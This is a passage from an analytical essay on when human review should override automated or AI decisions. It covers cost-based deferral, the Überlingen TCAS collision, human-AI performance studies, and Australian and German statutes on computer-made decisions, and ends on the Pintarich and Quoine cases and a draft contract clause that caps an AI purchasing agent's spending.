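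The threshold can also vary with the type of decision. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a single threshold cannot minimise losses when one kind of mistake is worse than another. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family without food and the office can recover most wrongful payments, it makes sense to review refusals and let grants through without review. California's law on AI in health insurance makes the same distinction between refusals and grants. Reviewers who can't check every case should take those where review is expected to prevent the largest losses, and each extra reviewer will then prevent less than the one before.

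Whether mistakes can be reversed also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter control over tasks with irreversible effects, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. In the benefits example, suppose a successful complaint reduces the loss from an error to £400. Prior review would then save only £14 per case, slightly less than its £15 cost, so later replacement would be the better choice. But if only half of the people with wrong decisions complain, the average loss is £1,200 and review saves £42 per case, which makes prior approval the better choice again. An office that relies on complaints therefore needs to know what share of people with wrong decisions complain.

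Sometimes the best choice is not to use the AI system at all. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool is worth using even when someone reviews every output, if checking an output takes much less effort than producing it, as when software extracts fields from a form. In work that depends heavily on judgement, checking may take nearly as much effort as deciding, so the tool saves little.

The most uncertain figure is usually h, the error rate that remains after review. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time once the error rate exceeds 4.5%. This holds only if the check catches every error. If it caught only 70%, as in the benefits example, the error rate would have to exceed 6.4%.

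*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in US food benefits, with AI flagging some cases and the rest getting ordinary review. When reviewers corrected every real error flagged, 27 jurisdictions met the study's target, but only 24 did when reviewers corrected 60% of them. Poor correction did more damage than missed flags because flagged cases got no second review. An office should measure h on its own cases before relying on the test.

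### Überlingen and the case for ranking a machine first

When there are only seconds to act, waiting for approval can do as much harm as the accident itself. The strongest precedent for giving the machine priority over the human comes from a mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It first warns a crew about nearby traffic, and if the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When two aircraft have the system, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

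A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, under the control of the Swiss centre in Zurich. One controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. The controller was busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, and the main telephone system was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

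*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings. At 21:34:49 UTC, 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. Seven seconds later, as the pilots began the descent, TCAS issued a climb advisory in their cockpit and a descend advisory in the Boeing's.

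The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS advisory to descend. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and gave the wrong position for the other aircraft. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not notice the message, which partly overlapped with a call from the Airbus. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

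TCAS could reverse an advisory only if, among other conditions, one aircraft had already passed the other's altitude by more than 100 feet. Because both aircraft were descending, these conditions were not met.

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but the BFU found that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so a rule had to put the same source first in every cockpit.

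The rules in force disagreed on whether pilots should put TCAS or air traffic control first. An international procedures manual described TCAS as assisting pilots and left them free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to air traffic control, while the European authorities' procedures put the TCAS advisory first, FlightGlobal reported. Training guidance from 1997 had already told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with air traffic control, according to a letter to governments from the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (2002).

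Before Überlingen, in January 2001, two Japanese airliners had already come within about ten metres of each other after one crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend and the other ignored an advisory to climb. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the report on that incident prompted a review of the rules while Überlingen was still under investigation. In August 2002, ICAO asked governments to urgently make clear that pilots must follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, and it strengthened its operating procedures in 2003.

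ICAO gave two reasons for this ranking. First, a controller may contradict the advisory without knowing about it. Second, the advisories in the two aircraft complement each other, so a pilot who does the opposite of one may fly into the other aircraft. Neither reason depends on TCAS having better judgement in general than a controller. TCAS has priority for one narrow task, for a few seconds, with information that the controller lacks.

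The present wording in UK law is a good model for other rules because it covers everyone involved. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* ranks the system's advisory above a controller's instruction. Pilots must follow the advisory even if the two conflict, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for separating the affected aircraft until the crew returns to its clearance or the controller issues a new one. Under *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

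A clear ranking has not produced reliable obedience. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to study how pilots responded to advisories in core European airspace. FlightGlobal reported that, of 1,184 advisories, pilots had correctly followed only 38% after eight seconds and had flown in the opposite direction in 33%. Most of these advisories told pilots to level off, and the study could not establish statistically how far poor compliance had reduced safety. Even so, compliance with corrective climb and descend advisories never exceeded 30%. Airbus had automated the manoeuvre partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The automatic version depends less on pilots remembering the rule, because the aircraft follows the advisory if they do nothing.

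A benefits office has much less reason to rank its software first. An official can usually phone the claimant and may learn something that isn't in the system, such as that their job ended in March.

### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

Outside emergencies, the case for human review depends heavily on whether a human improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard early evidence. It is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

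On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but they beat people alone by 0.64 overall. When people outperformed the AI, the combinations beat people alone by 0.46. They did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, so by the cost test, review would lose money however large L was. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

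These experiments mostly predate the current generation of AI, but newer evidence shows a similar pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse experiments on generative AI, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.35. The results varied widely between experiments, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Another synthesis, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), concludes that people often make decisions worse where the AI is already stronger than they are, unless the collaboration is designed to prevent this.

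*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception. Averaged over three scenarios, people who managed stock with both a conventional planning algorithm and a language model did about 10% better than the stronger of two alternatives: people with the algorithm alone, and the language model with the algorithm. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. For the benefits office, this suggests asking officials to investigate disputed facts, such as whether a job has ended, rather than to repeat the software's comparison of income records.

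"The better of the two" is also a demanding comparison. An office often does not know in advance whether its officials or its software will be more accurate. If a statute requires an official to decide, the office cannot use software alone, so the useful comparison is with an official working unaided. The evidence on that comparison favours adding AI.

### When people may be owed a human decision

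Suppose the office tests its software and finds that officials make the results slightly worse. It might still keep the officials, because accuracy is only one reason to have a human decide. A claimant may also be owed the chance to explain her situation to someone who can understand it, make an exception and answer for the outcome. The cost test leaves this out, since a claimant can be correctly refused without being heard.

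Goldenfein separates three aims of human oversight: better performance, the value of human agency, and a place for responsibility within an automated process. He regards all three as hard to demonstrate in practice, and warns that oversight can make people improperly responsible for what a system does. An official with two minutes for each file may be blamed for an error they had no fair chance to prevent.

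Human decisions can also harm other claimants. If they raise the error rate from 2% to 3%, an office handling 10,000 claims makes 100 more mistakes, and some of the people affected might have preferred a machine's decision. The argument for a human decision is therefore stronger for a custody dispute, where much depends on judgement and on hearing the people involved, than for a parking permit. For routine claims, an office could offer a human decision on request.

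If an official is involved to give the claimant a hearing, the official has to read what the claimant wrote and be free to act on it.

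## Writing the rule into legislation

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it. A benefits office can tell staff to check its software's recommendations, but it usually needs legislation to let the software decide claims or to let an official replace the software's decisions. Australia is a useful example because several of its statutes specify both whose decision the computer's output counts as and when a human may replace it. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a news count of 29 federal provisions, across 11 agencies, that authorised computers to make decisions by July 2017.

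### Authorising the computer

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, publishes advice for agencies that want new legislation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated on 5 March, requires express legislative authority for any system that will itself make an administrative decision under legislation. Without a new law, the benefits office could therefore probably use software to recommend refusals, but not to make them.

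Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the Secretary, the public servant who heads the department, very wide authority to use computer programs. In the Federal Register of Legislation (2019) version, the Secretary may arrange to use programs under the Secretary's control "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions" under social security law. The section does not distinguish between working out a payment rate and judging whether someone had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment.

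Australia's biosecurity law is more selective. The *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* added section 541A to the Biosecurity Act 2015, which controls pests and diseases in goods, ships and aircraft. The section lists the parts of the Act under which a computer may make decisions, with some exceptions. The Director of Biosecurity chooses the specific provisions within those parts by legislative instrument, a formal rule made under an Act. The instrument also states who may use the computer program and on what conditions. The 2021 Act also added section 20A to the Imported Food Control Act 1992. That section directly names the powers a computer may exercise, such as issuing food control certificates.

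The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (November 2025) warned that parliamentary committees generally expect the list of decisions that computers may make to be in the Act itself. It also advised agencies to consider reserving some functions for people, such as reviewing other decisions. Otherwise, a claimant refused by one program could have the appeal decided by another.

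### Decisions that call for judgement

The March 2026 note separates decisions that depend on objective criteria from those that involve judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence or has made reasonable efforts. An agency that wants software to make decisions that involve judgement should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. Senate committees will also examine whether the software could "fetter" a discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that someone should decide on their merits.

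Suppose the benefits statute provides that the office "may" refuse a claim when declared and recorded income differ. The claimant whose job ended in March can expect someone to consider whether to use that power against her. A program that refuses every mismatch has in practice changed "may" to "must" without Parliament amending the statute.

The November version suggested, as a partial solution, that agencies write procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker would always be satisfied of something or would always decide a particular way. A programmer could then code those cases, but such a procedure comes close to the fettering that the committees look for. Sending every case outside the procedure to an official makes it safer. The March version no longer contains the suggestion.

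The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide written with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department, is more cautious. It advises agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice, because the courts have not clearly settled whether every discretion must be exercised by a person. It also defines discretion broadly. A provision may involve discretion if it uses the word "may", offers a choice between options, or requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of something first.

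Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a formal decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Such a provision can also help to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR if it contains suitable safeguards.

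The German exclusion is easier to apply than the Australian advice, but section 35a is ordinary legislation, so the legislature can depart from it for a particular field. Benefits authorities instead follow section 31a of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless the individual case calls for an official. Section 35a also doesn't apply where an official signs whatever the software recommends, because the decision is then not fully automated. And it gives a legislature that wants automation a reason to abolish discretion. If the wording of the statute were "must refuse", the office could automate the refusal, but the claimant would lose any chance of an exception.

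A 2026 Australian bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, takes the opposite approach. Barlow reports in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that the bill expressly permits automation where a decision involves discretion, evaluative judgement or a state of mind. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describes the bill more modestly, saying it lets the scheme's agency use computers for some administrative tasks. The department's list of the amendments moved in the Senate in August, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*, includes none on automation.

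### Naming the person whose decision it is

Section 6A treats the program's decisions as the Secretary's own. The refusal has the same legal force as if the Secretary had made it, and the claimant can challenge it in the same way. The Department of Social Services gives the example of a rate calculator, whose results people can have reviewed as if the Secretary had decided them. Companies can agree by contract to attribute decisions in a similar way, but a statute also binds claimants who never agreed.

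Section 101B of the National Health Act 1953, which concerns pharmaceutical benefits, covers "administrative action" more generally, so it also applies when a computer exercises a power or complies with an obligation. Under AustLII's *National Health Act 1953*, the responsible person may be the Minister, the Secretary or the Chief Executive Medicare, depending on who arranged for the program. If the Minister arranged for it, the Minister answers for its decisions even though the Secretary controls the program. A drafter should have a good reason for separating responsibility from control.

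The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that the legislation must nominate a natural person, by position or title. But its list of usual nominees includes the agency itself, where the agency has legal personality. Naming a position seems better if the aim is to have a person reconsider a claim, because an agency can be sued but can't form a view about the claim.

UK social security law words the rule differently. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 (*Use of computers*) allows a decision to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This makes the officer responsible for running the computer properly, which is a duty an officer can perform.

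Attributing a computer's decision to an official can also affect rights of review. Many review schemes have separate rules for decisions that the head of an agency makes personally, because nobody more senior can review them. Section 541A therefore provides that a computer's decision does not count as one the Director made "personally" under the Act's review provisions. Without this clause, an importer could have lost a stage of review because the law treats the computer's decision as the Director's.

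### Giving a human the power to substitute another decision

To give a human authority over the computer, the statute must also let an official substitute their own decision for the computer's. The Australian provisions differ on when an official may do this.

| Provision | Who may substitute a decision | When |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security (Administration) Act, section 6A | No one under this section; the general review provisions apply | Not specified |
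| National Health Act, section 101B | The responsible Minister or official | The computer's decision is "incorrect" |
| Biosecurity Act, section 541A | A biosecurity officer | The decision is inconsistent with the Act's objects, or another is "more appropriate in the circumstances" |
| Imported Food Control Act, section 20A | An authorised officer | The same two grounds, with reference to that Act's object |

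Suppose a program refuses the claim because it counted wages from the job that ended in March. If entitlement depends on current income, the refusal is incorrect and either test lets an official replace it. Now suppose the program has the right income, but that income is £3 over the limit above which the office may refuse. The refusal is harsh but lawful, so it is hard to call incorrect. An official applying the biosecurity test could still grant the claim because granting it would be more appropriate.

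The November 2025 note recommended a power to replace the computer's decision whenever it is not "the correct or preferable one". Australian tribunals use this phrase when they review decisions on the merits. They look for the correct decision when the law allows only one, and the preferable decision when it allows several. The wording is useful because lawyers already know how to apply it. For decisions that involve no discretion, the narrower word "incorrect" may be enough.

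Who holds the power also matters. Section 541A gives it to any biosecurity officer, including one inspecting the cargo. Section 101B gives it to a minister or senior official, who is less likely to notice a mistake unless staff report it or can act on the minister's or official's behalf.

Both sections provide that the human "may" substitute a decision, but neither requires anyone to look for mistakes. The November note raised the question of whether the official should have a duty to consider using the power, on request or otherwise.

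Section 541A has a second, stronger rule of priority. An electronic decision has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with an earlier human decision about the same thing under the Act. If an officer orders a container held on Monday and the program releases it on Tuesday, the release has no effect, even if nobody notices the conflict. The rule doesn't apply when the program decides first, and its decision then stands until an officer replaces it. The Australian Government Solicitor's *29 June* (2026) lists a biosecurity amendment bill among those introduced on 1 July 2026, so a drafter who wants to copy section 541A should check the current text.

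### Publication and review

A claimant can't ask for a human decision if she doesn't know that a computer made the first one. The November note therefore recommended that the legislation require the agency to tell each person that an automated system decided their case. It also recommended publishing which decisions the system may make, what the agency has done to ensure that a human could validly have made the same decisions, and how it checks quality.

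Sections 6A and 101B contain no such duties. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use to make them. But a claimant cannot tell from a privacy policy whether the office automated her own refusal.

The March 2026 note asks agencies to work out how substitution fits with the ordinary appeal system. If the claimant appeals against a refusal and an official then substitutes a grant of half the amount, the statute should state whether her appeal continues against the new decision or she has to start again. A note under the substitution power in section 101B refers to the part of the Act that provides for review of substituted decisions.

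With standard provisions, agencies could avoid having to settle these points separately for each Act. According to the November note, the Attorney-General's Department was developing a framework that individual Acts could adopt. The government has since included the framework among its AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and review rights across federal services. Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts that a royal commission found unlawful in 2023. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article Chaney republished, says the government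 was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

The leading Australian case on human and computer decisions is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office calculated that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest.

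Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. Celantano wrote in his note that the tax had to be paid while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so he could take it to the bank.

On 8 December the office sent a letter under a Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. If this sum settled the debt, the office had waived all but about A$17,000 of the interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on the due date.

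Celantano had produced the letter by typing details into a computer template and had not read it before it went out. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. He also wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than A$75,000. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded A$344,604.90. It later told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. After further requests, it agreed to a partial waiver in May 2016.

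Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again. The two judges in the majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that, on the letter's natural reading, the lump sum discharged the whole debt. They still dismissed the appeal because, in their view, a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest.

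The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might be unable to rely on official letters. They thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, and noted that an agency would usually need evidence that no one had reached the conclusion in its letter.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, was handling that request and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. That official has still made a decision, even though it wasn't the one he intended.

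He also found it artificial to treat the letter as a valid decision about when Pintarich had to pay, but not as a decision about how much. He doubted that such cases would be rare, since departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk, and he wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static."

In October 2018 the High Court refused permission for a further appeal, as Huggins reports. The case left open the possibility of arguing that the letter was a contract, or that the office was estopped, meaning it could not go back on a statement Pintarich had relied on. He tried both arguments late in the proceedings, but the court refused to consider them because he had not raised them at trial.

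### When human priority hurts the person affected

Pintarich lost because the output ranked below a human decision. The letter favoured him, but it had no force unless an official had reached a conclusion. People usually propose giving human decisions priority to protect claimants from wrongful refusals, but the same rule can also undo a mistaken grant. The recipient has only the letter, while the agency knows far more about what its officials were thinking.

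In principle, a claimant could use the same reasoning. If software sends her a refusal that no official considered, and no statute authorises the software to decide, she could argue that no decision has been made and her claim is still open. But she may not know that, and without a decision she may have nothing to appeal against.

Section 541A, enacted three years after the judgment, exempts biosecurity decisions from the majority's requirement. It allows an electronic decision to be made "without any state of mind being formed". An importer's automated release therefore counts as a decision even if no officer thought about the goods. The release is still less secure than a human one, because an officer may replace it. The section sets no time limit on this power, although the November 2025 note advises drafters to consider one.

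Even a provision like section 6A might not have helped Pintarich. That section treats decisions a computer makes under an arrangement as the Secretary's, and the tax office could have argued that its template only produced letters. A benefits statute could provide: "A notice the system sends has effect as the Secretary's decision until an officer replaces it, whether or not anyone considered the claim." It could also prevent the benefits office from recovering money paid before the replacement, unless the claimant knew of the mistake or caused it. The office would then bear the cost of its own errors and have a reason to check its letters.

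### The official who never saw the case

One objection to attribution is that it is a pretence. The Secretary of a large department has never heard of the claimant, so a rule that treats the refusal as the Secretary's decision names an official as the decision-maker even though nobody considered the claimant's case.

But administrative law has long accepted that the person named on a decision may know nothing about it. In Pintarich, Parliament had given the Commissioner of Taxation the power to waive interest, and the Commissioner had delegated it to the office of Deputy Commissioner. Celantano was authorised to use this power in the Deputy Commissioner's name. There was no evidence that the Deputy Commissioner had personally considered the request, and no judge thought this mattered.

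The classic authority is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 English case about the wartime requisition of a factory. The Court of Appeal held that an official could exercise a minister's power in the minister's name, because ministers had too many decisions to make personally. The minister still answered to Parliament for the result. Formal delegation has a similar effect. Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, a delegate's act counts as the act of the person who delegated the power.

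This answers the complaint that the named official did not look at the file, but only partly answers the complaint that nobody did. When a power depends on someone's opinion or state of mind, the 1901 Act lets a delegate act on their own opinion or state of mind. The judgment therefore passes to another person, who has duties, can explain the decision and can refuse to make it. In law, a computer program has no duties and can neither explain a decision nor refuse to make one, so attribution cannot be justified simply as another form of delegation.

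The better justification is that the named official answers for the system. Section 541A requires the Director to take reasonable steps to ensure that electronic decisions are consistent with the Act's objects and rest on grounds a biosecurity officer could have used. A court or an auditor can ask what those steps were. Section 6A puts the program under the Secretary's control but imposes no comparable duty, so attributing the program's decisions to the Secretary provides weaker accountability. Restricting who may switch the system on also strengthens accountability. Under the Imported Food Control Act, the Secretary may delegate the computer powers only to senior executives.

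Duties like these still depend on someone performing them. In October 2026, Australia's employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated welfare penalties, more than two years after suspensions began over an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports advocates' concern that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making. Throughout that period, social security law named the Secretary as the decision-maker for computer decisions.

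When fixed criteria determine a decision, such as a payment rate, the claimant may need only an official who is responsible for a well-tested program. But if the statute requires someone to weigh her circumstances, responsibility for the program is not a substitute for doing so, and the drafter should reserve the decision for an official who has her file.

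## Writing the rule into a contract

A contract binds only the people and companies that agree to it, but they can write a far more specific subordination rule than a legislature would, including a price limit and a list of names.

A hotel company that uses an AI purchasing agent to compare prices and send orders to sellers may want a manager to approve expensive orders. The hotel (the deployer) can put that rule in its contract with each seller, its contract with the software firm that supplies the agent (the provider), or both. In a seller's contract, it can make approval a condition, so that an unapproved order creates no debt. In the provider's contract, it can require a spending limit, an approval gate, records of every order and a way to stop the agent. If the provider fails to supply these, an unapproved order may still be binding, but the hotel can claim money from the provider or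 end their contract.

Lawyers have standard contract terms for this. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for instance that the agent's limit is set at £10,000. An indemnity is a promise to cover a specified loss, such as the cost of cancelling an order the agent should not have sent. A right to terminate lets the hotel leave a provider it no longer trusts.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for businesses whose systems deal with each other. The European Law Institute, for which the draft was written, has not yet adopted it. In one term, each party warrants that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. Another term lets the parties list the systems they may use. In one version of that term, a party that uses an unlisted system must accept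 the legal effects of whatever that system does and compensate the other party for its losses.

### The default when the contract is silent

An order generally needs no human review unless a contract requires it. In the US, this rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every state has enacted. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Under the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines. If the hotel's agent orders 200 beds and the seller's software accepts, the hotel has bought them, even if no employee saw the order.

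The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with a company's machine, if the machine gave no chance to correct them. No contract can remove this right. But the right covers only mistakes made by people, so the hotel could not use it to undo its agent's order.

In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the "sole ground" that no person reviewed it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its accompanying guide that other grounds remain available, such as a contractual requirement for human involvement. An approval clause is therefore compatible with the Model Law.

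Under Article 7, the parties may agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under the optional Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

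An approval clause has to state what happens without approval. "The Buyer's managers will review orders above £10,000" only describes a practice, so a court could easily enforce an order that nobody reviewed. The hotel should also check whether the rest of the contract may contain a promise like the one in the European Law Institute draft, where the parties agree not to challenge an action solely because no human supervised it. The draft still allows challenges based on other terms, so the hotel could rely on a spending limit if it had written one into the contract.

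### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows what can happen to a company that has not secured a right to review what its software does. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program to match, so the program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges. The number of offers gradually fell.

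B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that calculated its prices from the offers on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April, Quoine's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

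Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one side is mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knows it. But no person on either side knew that these trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority considered the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The majority considered his knowledge from the programming until the contract formed, so a trader who discovers an error and leaves the program running cannot rely on having been unaware of it when the program was written.

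The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. It had pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court agreed with the trial judge that no term of the contract gave it that right.

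The majority refused to ask what human traders would have agreed if they had met just before the trades. The parties had committed themselves to trading by program and had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review" the results. A company that wants a human to make the final decision should therefore negotiate for that right beforehand.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have set the trades aside because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think the parties had submitted to them unconditionally.

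Suppose the hotel's agent misreads a stock list and offers £40,000 for beds worth £4,000, and the seller's software accepts at once. On the majority's approach, the hotel would have to show that the seller's programmers or operators knew, or should have known, of such mistakes and were exploiting them. On Mance's approach, the hotel would only have to show that any reasonable seller would have spotted the error.

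The majority's test is also hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent may respond differently to the same request and no programmer wrote its behaviour line by line. The trial judge expected the law to develop for such systems. The decision is persuasive but not binding in English courts. The majority relied partly on a 2007 English case in which the High Court held that insurers were bound by policies their software had issued automatically, even while they were unaware of them.

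### Sellers who do not know about the limit

Under agency law, a spending limit in the hotel's contract with its provider does not bind a seller that never agreed to it and had no notice of it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, as Open Casebook quotes it, gives an agent actual authority to do what the principal has communicated, as the agent reasonably understands it. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If a hotel's buyer has ordered furniture from the same firm for years, the hotel is still bound by her £40,000 order even if a private memo limited her to £10,000. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer makes the same point about internal policies and instructions generally.

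Since software cannot be an agent in law, these rules apply only by analogy. *Agentic AI* (2026), a set of training slides from the US law firm Wilson Sonsini, treats the system's programming and instructions as its actual authority. Its apparent authority would come from the hotel's conduct in opening an account with the seller, connecting the software to it and paying the earlier invoices. A court might instead skip agency law and treat the order as the hotel's own message, which is roughly what Article 7 of the Model Law does. Either way, the seller can probably rely on the order unless something about it should have raised doubts, such as a 40-room hotel ordering 5,000 beds.

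*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer scientists usually model only the user and the agent, whereas agency law is also concerned with what outsiders know. The paper calls this the disclosure problem. For example, a hotel can test its limit thoroughly with the provider and still leave every seller unaware of it.

A principal can restrict apparent authority by telling the other party about the limit, as the lawyer Ham explains in *Apparent Authority Agency Law*, but a restriction that outsiders don't know about has no such effect. Once the seller has read that the agent cannot spend more than £10,000 without approval, it can no longer reasonably believe that an unapproved £40,000 order is authorised. The notice has to arrive before the contract forms, because a message sent after the seller accepts is only a request to cancel.

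The hotel could give notice in signed terms or in the text of each order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that providers consider technical protocols for telling merchants the limits of an agent's authority to buy. These protocols need to include the limits as well as the buyer's identity because, as FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* warns, an authenticated transaction is not necessarily authorised.

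The outcome is less clear if the seller's software receives the limit and ignores it. We think the seller should count as having notice, because it chose to accept orders in that format and could have programmed its software to read the limit. A seller could reply that nobody at the company saw the limit, an argument that signed terms would avoid.

### A model clause for a purchasing agent

The following clause assumes English law. The first two paragraphs belong in the hotel's contract with each seller, and the other two in its contract with the provider.

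> 1. The Buyer's purchasing software may order goods costing up to £10,000. Orders to the same Seller on the same day count as one order.
>
> 2. An order above £10,000 does not bind the Buyer until the Seller has received written approval of that order from a person named in the Schedule.
>
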